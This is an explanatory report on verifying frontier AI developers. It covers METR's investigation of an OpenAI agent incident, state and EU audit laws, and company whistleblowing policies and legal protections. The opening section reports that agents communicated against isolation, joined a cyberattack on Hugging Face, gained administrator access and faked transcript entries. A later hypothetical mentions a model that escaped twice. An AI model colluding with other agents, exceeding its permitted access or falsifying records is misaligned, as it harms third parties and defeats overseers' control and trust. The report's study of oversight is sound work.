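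The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in outline, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private report to the company had more than 100. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response. According to a statement on the title page, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One of the noted cuts removed information about how the main model was trained and used, which a reader would want in order to judge OpenAI.

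### Good evidence about the agents, little about the company

METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, and as far as the researchers could tell, these were all small experiments.

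This is strong evidence because outsiders read the agents' messages and reasoning for themselves. It also gave the public an account of the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's first one.

The evidence about OpenAI is much weaker. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and credentials for several internal systems. Whether OpenAI should have acted on the warning signs is probably the most important question about its conduct, but METR's terms excluded that question.

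OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It says that the company investigated why its safeguards failed and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI also drew on METR's work in writing it, so where the two reports agree about the agents, they mostly repeat the same evidence. METR's report provides no evidence for OpenAI's description of its own safeguards. The four questions also apply to CrowdStrike's work.

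A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where METR's report was also posted, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't offer it. That seems right for questions about the company's conduct. Still, METR is reasonable to call its early access valuable, because the public would know far less about what the agents did if OpenAI had not consented. In November the California attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, and the case may bring out records that METR was not allowed to ask for.

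### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator could fix several of the problems METR had. They could look at a warning sign in May, for example, without waiting for an invitation in July. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from limited-duration audits to continuous verification that can withstand deception. An embedded evaluator would be closer to the top level than METR's visit was, but only with enough access, including to the company's files.

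The pledges are voluntary, so anyone checking what a company has carried out has to ask it for the evaluator's name, the start date and the written terms. The terms should say which systems the evaluator can enter and whether it can publish without permission. Until a company produces them, it has only announced a plan. METR's work in August doesn't count towards the pledge, because it came earlier and ended after six days.

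The balance of power between auditors and laboratories may not have changed quickly. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes METR's Rif Saurous, who told a California Senate hearing in October, a month after the pledges, that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work would continue.

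### Verification by law

The laws offer other routes, and they differ in who picks the assessor and what the assessor looks at.

| | Who picks the assessor | What the assessor examines | Who reads the result | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois: SB 315** | The developer | The developer's compliance | The state, in redacted form; the Act also has rules on publication | Yearly from 2028 |
| **California: SB 813** | The developer, if it wants one, from organisations the state has approved | The risks of a system or model | The Act doesn't say | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
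| **California: AB 1405** | The customer, from a state registry | Compliance with state law | The audited company | 1 January 2029 |
| **EU: AI Act** | The AI Office, which can do the work itself | Compliance, or systemic risk | The AI Office | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

**Illinois** requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026), another law firm, compares this with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires.

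Much of a compliance audit involves checking whether a company did what it promised in its own framework. The audit doesn't test whether a model is safe. If a developer promises to "consider" outside testing before each release, and minutes show that a meeting discussed it for five minutes and rejected it, the developer has complied. An audit is much more useful when the promise is precise, because the auditor can check it against unredacted records that a journalist can't see.

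**California** took a voluntary approach. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. They may take payment from the company they assess, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes clear that no developer has to hire one. (The site's summary also describes a new state safety commission, which the law doesn't create, so it is worth reading the text itself.)

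These organisations must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, but only on their methods, funding and governance, and any changes to their applications. They don't have to report what they found at any company. A company could therefore commission an assessment and keep an unfavourable result to itself. A good result gives it some help in court, where an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its model caused harm.

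From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells audits of AI systems' compliance with state law to register, and will let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct. The bill's independence rules became weaker before it passed. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, though it also forbids an audit where a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

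New York left mandatory audits out of the RAISE Act, although advocates had pushed for them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The state has an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which is public, so the centre need not depend on developers' fees as a hired auditor does. But without an audit requirement, it would probably need a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model or read internal records. Anyone citing its work should ask who requested the evaluation, whether it covered the model or the company's procedures, and whether the centre can publish the results.

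**The EU** gives its regulator the strongest position. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access to the model, including its source code. It can use this power to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk. The company can't choose the assessor or limit the questions. As with the Office's other records, though, the public may never read the results.

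### What California may do next

The weaknesses of California's voluntary scheme were already a political issue by November. A panel of four experts convened by Newsom recommended that the state require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters adds that the panel wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

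Having the state assign auditors matters most for independence. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year, even if payment for this year's audit doesn't depend on the result. With state assignment, the company could still pay for the audit but would have less power over the auditor.

These are only recommendations. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the Legislature returns on 7 December and that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to follow through. Wiblin strongly supports the plan and is urging people to campaign for it.

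### The Carnegie report

The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by Ziosi and others, makes the fullest case for verification under SB 53. It starts from an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies write most of that evidence, so this only works if their accounts are reliable.

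The recommendations for California include seeking sufficient information on serious incidents and strengthening the organisations and methods that evaluate AI models and companies. They also include preparing for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems fully automate AI research and progress might speed up dramatically.

Early decisions, such as which companies the law covers and how officials sort the incident information they receive, will probably shape how the state manages these risks for years. Other governments will probably face the same problems, since many will want proof that a model was properly tested before they allow it into their countries.

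The argument about evidence is convincing, and the Hugging Face case supports it, since outsiders with transcripts improved on the company's explanation. The recommendation to strengthen the evaluators is harder to act on because it leaves open how much power they should have. A state could fund excellent evaluators who still couldn't examine a company unless it invited them.

The report's contributors also have ties to several sides of the issue. Besides the two writers who moved to Anthropic and Cal OES, Dean Ball, a member of its advisory group, now works at OpenAI. Another writer, Conrad Stosz, is at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and evaluates AI systems. People with this expertise tend to come from a few places, which is also a problem for auditing.

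### The objections

Cost is the weakest objection in the case of the largest developers. METR used about $400,000 of computing in six days, less than 0.1% of any large developer's yearly revenue, not counting anyone's time. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the auditor programme, in an earlier version of the bill, would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. That is a considerable expense for a registry, but fees from auditors are meant to cover at least part of it.

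Secrecy is a more serious concern, because an auditor who knows how a company protects its model weights is one more person a spy could target. Illinois allows a ban on note-taking, which protects secrets but makes it harder for auditors to support a finding that the company disputes. METR's arrangement with OpenAI looks better. Its researchers read unredacted transcripts, gave OpenAI a full private report and published a shorter one that marks where they had to paraphrase. If a regulator also received the full report, the company's power to edit the public one would matter less.

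**There may not be enough auditors.** MultiState counts roughly a year and a half from the signing of SB 315 to build the expertise that Illinois's audits need. BSA, a software industry group, opposed SB 813 partly because it thought a state scheme was premature and the bill's safeguards for auditors' competence were too weak. BSA's members have an interest in lighter regulation, but the shortage looks real. Three experienced researchers had to hand much of the Hugging Face analysis to an AI model they did not fully trust. The shortage also makes it harder to keep auditors independent, because a strict ban on moving between auditors and laboratories would shrink the pool further. This is a good reason to start training auditors now, but not to delay the audits, since few people will train for the work unless the law requires audits.

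The strongest objection to outside audits is that they can give false assurance. "Independently audited" sounds like "safe", and companies will want customers to take it that way. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that a company fully complies with a framework that commits it to very little. SB 813 addresses part of the problem by requiring the state to publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers will look for that statement on an agency's website.

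Audits can also be too slow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that verification may not protect the public from a sudden danger unless the government can also act on what it learns. A yearly audit would do little against an attack that lasts a few days, like the one on Hugging Face. It might still have caught the unauthorised message boards in the months before the attack, if the auditor had been free to examine what happened in May.

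## How to judge a company's internal whistleblowing channel

Employees who work on a model may notice a problem within a day, when a yearly audit could miss it for months. Whether they tell anyone who can fix it depends partly on the company's internal channel for raising concerns. Outsiders will almost never see the reports, so they have to judge the channel by its written rules, the related contracts and what employees think of it.

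### What the law requires

SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. This test is looser than the "reasonable cause" an employee needs for the Act's protection against retaliation.

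The company must update that employee every month on the investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors every quarter.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can either display a notice in the workplace at all times, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. A journalist can check this duty more easily than the others by asking a few safety researchers whether they have ever seen a notice.

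The Act does not require a company to publish its whistleblowing policy, so a company could comply fully without any outsider being able to tell.

The EU's Code of Practice is less strict because its safety chapter lists whistleblowing measures only as examples of a healthy risk culture. These include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, making the policy easy to find, and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. A signatory that falls short on one of them has not necessarily broken the Code.

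### What to ask about the channel

The first thing to check is who may use the channel. SB 53 guarantees one only to covered employees, so an engineer on another team who finds a falsified test result has no right to it under the Act. Former employees, who often have the least to lose by speaking, have no such right either. Contractors may have fewer options even where a policy includes them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that some channels, such as talking to an HR representative, are open only to current employees.

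The next question is whether staff can report a danger that breaks no rule, and whether the company treats such a report differently from a report of misconduct. The policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns". A report of misconduct can lead to an investigation, with interviews and documents. For a safety concern, the Compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. Compliance can therefore close the report even if the employee still thinks the decision was dangerous.

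The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why it matters whether a report is classed as misconduct or as a safety concern. If an OpenAI researcher had objected that the model needed the special safeguards, the objection would have counted as misconduct if treated as an alleged violation of the law. As a safety concern, it might have gone to the Safety Advisory Group, which had already agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The policy allows either classification, because it lists non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern and intentional violations of safety policies as misconduct.

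Whistleblowers' reports should not go to the company's legal department, because its lawyers have to act in the company's interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier arrangements for this reason. OpenAI's 2026 policy puts Compliance in charge. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) welcomed that change in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), but found it unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.

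SB 53 offers little help when a report accuses someone senior. The company may leave an accused officer or director out of the quarterly sharing of reports, but the text doesn't expressly require it to. The law also doesn't specify who should investigate a chief executive. A good policy would name an investigator in advance, such as a board committee with its own lawyers. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, and says it may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious, but it sets out no separate route for complaints about its leaders.

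Anonymity is hardest to keep in a small team. If only four people knew that a team had skipped a test, an anonymous report about it narrows the suspects to four, however good the software is. The employee could leave out details, but OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. SB 53 makes this slightly worse because it requires the company to share disclosures with its leadership but doesn't require anyone to remove identifying details first. An examiner should ask who edits the reports before directors read them.

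OpenAI promises not to reveal information from which someone could indirectly deduce a reporter's identity, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. This is the right promise for a small team, but it is in the policy's EU appendix, and employees in San Francisco have no written equivalent.

Almost every policy bans retaliation, so it is more useful to look at whether the company checks for it afterwards. OpenAI says it may contact people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes for certain types of concern, and its examples include harassment and retaliation but not safety. The period is also short, since a bad performance review or a missed promotion might come six months later. A company could instead track the pay, promotions and departures of people who reported under their own names. It can't do that for anonymous reporters, who would have to report any retaliation through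 the hotline themselves.

AIWI cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people try to raise a problem inside the company first, so internal whistleblowers would make up most of the cases even if reporting to the government were just as risky. The figure alone is therefore not a reason to avoid internal channels.

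### What the companies have published

AIWI has campaigned since 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and then the results. It argues that many of AI's risks will be visible only to insiders, who need a safe way to raise them, and that outsiders can't assess a company's channel while its policy is secret. It also argues that publication wouldn't harm the companies because these policies contain no trade secrets, which seems right. The Information reports that one unnamed company responded to the request by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

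Among the large American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have published a policy.

| | SB 53's minimum | OpenAI's policy of January 2026 | Anthropic's published policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may use it** | Covered employees | Employees, interns and contractors; former staff where EU law requires | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| **What they may report** | Danger from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Misconduct, and any good-faith safety concern | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
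| **Anonymous route** | Required | The Integrity Line, which allows replies | NAVEX, an outside reporting service |
| **Outcomes published** | Not required | No | No |

OpenAI's policy is the broader of the two. AIWI made 13 recommendations about the previous version and found that the new one at least partly addressed 8 of them, though OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when it received the recommendations.

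The clearest gap between SB 53 and OpenAI's policy is in how often employees get updates on their reports. If an employee files a report on 11 January 2027 and the company finishes reviewing it on 20 May, SB 53 requires an update every month until then. Under OpenAI's policy, an employee who reports misconduct would get an acknowledgement by 13 January, an update by 10 February and a message at the end. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only that Compliance will follow up and say when the review is over, so the employee could hear nothing for four months. OpenAI may well send monthly updates anyway because the law requires them, but an employee who reads only the policy wouldn't know to expect them.

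AIWI also points out that the policy doesn't mention quarterly reports to directors or a yearly notice of rights. The criticism about the notice is a little harsh, because a company that keeps a notice on display doesn't have to send one every year.

Anthropic's policy is much narrower. According to AIWI, it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. It's unclear whether anyone can use the policy to report a breach of the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is probably the document that binds Anthropic under SB 53. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* doesn't clarify this, because its list of channels also describes the anonymous channel as being for violations of Responsible Scaling Policy commitments.

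Tying a channel to a company's own promises has another drawback. If the company weakens its safety framework, the channel covers less, even if the wording of the whistleblowing policy stays the same. In February, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause, so its employees can no longer report a failure to pause as a breach of that commitment.

As of late January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. The campaign's scoreboard on AIWI's *AI Companies* page also marks Mistral and Anthropic as not having published one. Anthropic is marked this way either because the table is out of date or because its policy covers so little. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy that was not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

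AIWI thinks a private policy is unlikely to be better than OpenAI's, but companies with private policies could easily prove AIWI wrong. A journalist can start by asking for the notices that SB 53 requires these companies to give their safety staff, since those are already written.

### How a contract can defeat the policy

OpenAI introduced its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024. The following month, OpenAI was criticised for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promises not to speak negatively about the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity (stock compensation they had already earned). Employees could therefore report a danger anonymously while they worked there, but had a strong financial reason to keep quiet once they left.

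Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement with the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked nearly $2 million and that the agreement would have bound him for life. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. According to The Information, whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate.

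In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking up. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because those laws protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous process for current and former employees to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) adds that they wanted researchers to be able to warn the public without fear of retaliation.

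They have since got some of this. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms and in October 2024 became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, which was three pages long and is now thirteen. SB 53 then required an anonymous channel and let covered employees report catastrophic dangers even if they break no law. It did not give former employees a channel or bring in an independent organisation. The Information notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

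SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop a covered employee from taking a qualifying concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside safety groups. OpenAI still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

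Companies and employees can disagree about where raising a concern becomes leaking. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reports that OpenAI said three safety researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute.

Anyone judging a channel should therefore ask for the company's standard employment contract, confidentiality agreement, severance agreement and equity terms as well as its policy. Former employees may have copies, though they should check with a lawyer before sharing them. The clauses to look for are those that:

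- ban criticism of the company;
- require permission before talking to a government agency;
- let the company cancel or take back shares;
- keep the agreement itself secret.

Even without such a clause, a promise in a policy may be hard to enforce in court. AIWI explains that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it says so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", which means the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. The statute may be the only protection for an employee who relies on the policy alone.

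### What a low number of reports means

Suppose two companies each received two safety reports last year. At the first, two employees noticed a problem and both reported it. At the second, twenty employees noticed a problem and eighteen kept quiet. The totals are the same, but the second company is much worse off and may not know it.

A high number of reports can even be a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented fines and lawsuits, because well-run companies may be better both at encouraging reports and at avoiding trouble. But it is a good reason not to praise a company for receiving few reports.

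The obvious way to find out whether employees trust a channel or are just keeping quiet is to ask them, but the surveys so far are weak. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

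The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so some of the 82% may only have doubted a sales claim. It was also about meetings, and someone who stays quiet in front of their boss might still use an anonymous hotline. Before quoting the figure, it is worth checking how many people the agency asked and whether they worked at frontier developers.

AIWI's own interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers are more relevant. AIWI says that a large share didn't know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. Some suspected that reporting would be useless or even a trap. One former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. A company could easily fix that. AIWI's campaign page gives no sample size or percentages, however, and AIWI may hear disproportionately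 from people who are already worried.

AIWI and Coventry University may produce a better survey. They have invited staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI to answer questions about disclosure channels and barriers to speaking up. The survey won't rank the companies, so it can show whether the industry has a problem but probably not whether a particular developer does. Verifying anonymous respondents is also awkward. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" at the top of the survey page, but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A company's own hotline can contradict its privacy promises in the same way, which a nervous employee would notice.

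In a survey of more than 1,000 Americans for the law firm Outten & Golden, a third said they would not report misconduct because they feared the consequences (*National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point*, 2026). The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject. Still, the result suggests that some silence is normal in any workplace, and that an AI company would need to show its staff are less afraid than most before treating a low number of reports as good news.

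Several other kinds of evidence help to separate few problems from little trust:

- **Staff surveys by the company.** If nearly everyone knows how to report and says they would, a low count probably does mean few problems.
- **What happened to the people who reported.** If most of them left within a year, their colleagues will have noticed.
- **The share of anonymous reports.** A rising share may mean that staff are becoming more afraid, or only that the company has made the hotline easier to find.
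- **Outcomes and appeals.** Employees have little reason to use a channel that never changes a decision.
- **Leaks.** If a problem reaches the press and nobody had reported it internally, employees probably didn't trust the channel. If somebody had, the company needs to explain what it did with the report.

Judging an internal channel by leaks requires some care, because the public mostly hears about cases in which the channel failed. AIWI looked at six publicly named whistleblowers and found that all had tried internal channels before going outside the company. This is evidence against the idea that whistleblowers rush to the press, but it doesn't show how often internal reports succeed, because an employee whose company fixes the problem has no reason to become a public whistleblower.

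None of the six developers on AIWI's scoreboard publishes information about outcomes. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases, so it is hard to argue that publishing is impossible. A developer with only two or three reports might reasonably worry that the figures would identify someone, but it could combine several years of data or publish only the results of its staff survey.

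The California attorney general's yearly summary won't show how well a particular developer's internal channel works, because it will cover only reports made to the state and combine them across companies. An outsider has to ask the company directly. A good question is how many of the people who raised a safety concern under their own names in the past two years still work there.

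## What protection a whistleblower has

An employee who distrusts the company's internal channel, or has used it without result, may consider going to the authorities. Whether the law protects them depends on who they are, what they know, whom they tell, what they can prove and what a court can order. Falling short on one of these points can be enough to lose the protection. For example, SB 53 does not protect a risk assessor who takes excellent evidence of a dangerous model to a newspaper.

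### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer, large or small, from retaliating against a covered employee for making a protected disclosure. The law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". No court is known to have interpreted the phrase.

Someone who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons clearly meets the definition. A security engineer who guards model weights probably does too, since a theft of weights can be a critical safety incident. An engineer who keeps the training computers running probably doesn't. The definition depends on responsibilities, so emails or performance goals that assign someone safety work would be better evidence than a job title. The definition doesn't mention contractors, advisers or former employees.

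SB 53 may not protect even some safety staff, because critical safety incidents are a narrow category. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. On those facts, SB 53 would do little for her even if she could prove retaliation, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not normally cover harm to children from a chatbot.

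Employees who aren't sure whether SB 53 covers them can look at the notice of rights that the law requires. If a company sends the notice to particular people each year and has them acknowledge it, the company will find it hard to argue later that those people weren't covered. A notice posted on the office wall is much weaker evidence that a particular person is covered.

### What a covered employee may report, and to whom

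A covered employee can report either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. In both cases they need "reasonable cause to believe" that their information shows the danger or violation, but they don't have to be right.

A violation is usually easier to report than a danger. An employee who knows that the company skipped a test promised in its safety framework doesn't need to show that skipping it was dangerous, because breaking the framework is itself a violation. To report a danger, the employee has to connect what they know to harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. A general concern that the company's models are getting too powerful is probably not specific enough, but a report that it switched off the monitor on a model that had already escaped twice might be.

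The anonymous internal channel requires only good faith, a looser test than the one for protection. Someone with an honest but poorly founded worry is therefore entitled to report it there, but may have no protection under SB 53 if the company works out who they are.

The Act also protects disclosures only to the recipients listed in its rule on contracts: the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Cal OES is not among them, although it collects the companies' incident reports. If a safety researcher learned that the company had hidden a critical safety incident and reported it to Cal OES, SB 53 would not protect that report, although California's general whistleblower law probably would. The attorney general is the safer choice, and covered employees can use the whistleblower hotline that the attorney general's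 office already runs.

A report to the attorney general may reach more people, because his office can share it with other parts of government under the same rules as an incident report. Those rules require the office to consider trade secrets and security first but do not mention the employee's identity, so other agencies could learn the name of an employee who signs a report. The attorney general must protect the employee's identity in the yearly summary.

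SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. An assessor who works on a model for the military should have a lawyer check whether such a contract restricts what they can tell the state.

The attorney general of California has good reason to want these reports. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, an employee could give him information that the company's lawyers have not.

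### What the employee must prove, and what they can win

Most employers don't give whistleblowing as the reason for a dismissal, so SB 53 splits the burden of proof. The employee first has to show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them, though it doesn't have to be the main reason. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

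Suppose an assessor writes to the attorney general on 1 March and her employer fires her on 20 March for missing deadlines. She shows that her manager knew about the letter and that two colleagues who missed as many deadlines only got warnings. A court could well find that the letter contributed to the firing. The company would then have to show not only that she missed the deadlines, but that it would have fired her for them even if she hadn't written the letter. That would be difficult because it only warned the two colleagues.

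The employee can ask a court for a temporary injunction while the case continues, which might put her back in her job. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. Early relief could matter a great deal, because if a safety researcher wins her case two years later, the model she was worried about may already have been released. The company can still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

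If a whistleblower wins her case, the court can order the company to pay her reasonable legal fees. SB 53 does not set an amount for damages or provide a reward, but its remedies are in addition to those available under other California laws.

SB 53 sets no fine for retaliation against whistleblowers. Its penalty clause covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures by a company to follow its own safety framework. Under that clause, a company can be fined for failing to publish a model report, but not for firing the employee who pointed this out.

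### California's general whistleblower law

Engineers, accountants and others outside safety work can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. It forbids employers to retaliate against employees for disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. The employee can report the violation to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The burden of proof shifts to the employer in the same way as under SB 53, and an employee who wins the case can recover legal fees.

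SB 53 leaves this law intact and states that non-covered employees can use it to report violations of SB 53. This makes the covered-employee limit less important, because an engineer in any department can tell the attorney general that the company has broken its framework or lied about a catastrophic risk.

An engineer who knows of a danger but not of any broken law has no such right, a gap that the signatories of the 2024 open letter complained about. The engineer should look for any part of the problem that does break a law, such as an unkept commitment in the framework, a misleading statement or a missing report.

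A former employee's lawsuit may test the limits of that approach. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026), Devin Kim, an early hire at xAI, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in a California court in June. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, rejected his attempts to add safeguards to the chatbot Grok, then abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the leadership. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

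SB 53 took effect more than three months after Kim lost his job, so he has to rely on older law. He alleges in his complaint that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Because this presents his concerns about danger as concerns about illegality, a court may have to decide whether warning that a company will break the law counts as reporting a violation. If Kim wins on that point, engineers in California will have considerably more protection than they seem to have now.

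### Three cases

A risk assessor at a large developer learns that managers released a model without a cyberattack test that the framework requires, and she writes to the attorney general. Her job makes her a covered employee, the breach of the framework violates SB 53, and the attorney general is one of the recipients the Act lists. If her employer demotes her, she can use SB 53's burden of proof and seek an injunction. Her case is about as strong as a whistleblower's can be under the Act, but she still has to show that her letter contributed to the demotion.

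If an engineer who builds billing software sees the same release records as the assessor and writes the same letter, SB 53 does not protect him. The general law does, because he is reporting a violation to a government agency. If the framework had never promised the test, the assessor would still be protected if she wrote to the attorney general and reasonably believed that the untested model posed a catastrophic danger. The engineer, however, would have no clear protection in California for sending the same warning.

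Neither SB 53 nor the general law protects a safety researcher who tells a journalist, or a friend at an outside research group, about the skipped test, however serious the danger is. If she had written to the attorney general first, the law would protect that letter, but the company could still dismiss her for revealing confidential information in the later conversation. If it had already begun to punish her for the letter, though, she could argue that the leak was only a pretext for dismissing her.

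### Outside California

In **New York**, the main protection is section 740 of the Labor Law, which covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of the law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Section 740 has no covered-employee test, so the billing engineer in New York could report the untested model even if the company had broken no rule. Before going to a public body, he usually has to make a good-faith effort to tell his employer, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger.

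**Illinois's** general Whistleblower Act, broadened in 2025, protects employees who tell a government agency or their own supervisors or directors about violations or substantial and specific dangers. Employees need only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than reasonable cause.

Since 2 August 2026, **the EU**'s general Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. Once someone shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that the harm was justified.

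The AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People can send encrypted reports in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The Directive covers only breaches, not every danger, but providers of models with systemic risk have a legal duty to assess and reduce that risk. An employee in Paris can therefore often describe a danger as a breach more easily than one in San Francisco.

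The Directive can protect someone who goes to the press. They must normally have reported first and seen no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. They can skip this step if, for example, they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. But the Directive's protection comes through the national laws of member states, so an American employee who sends a report to Brussels probably can't rely on it against an employer in California.

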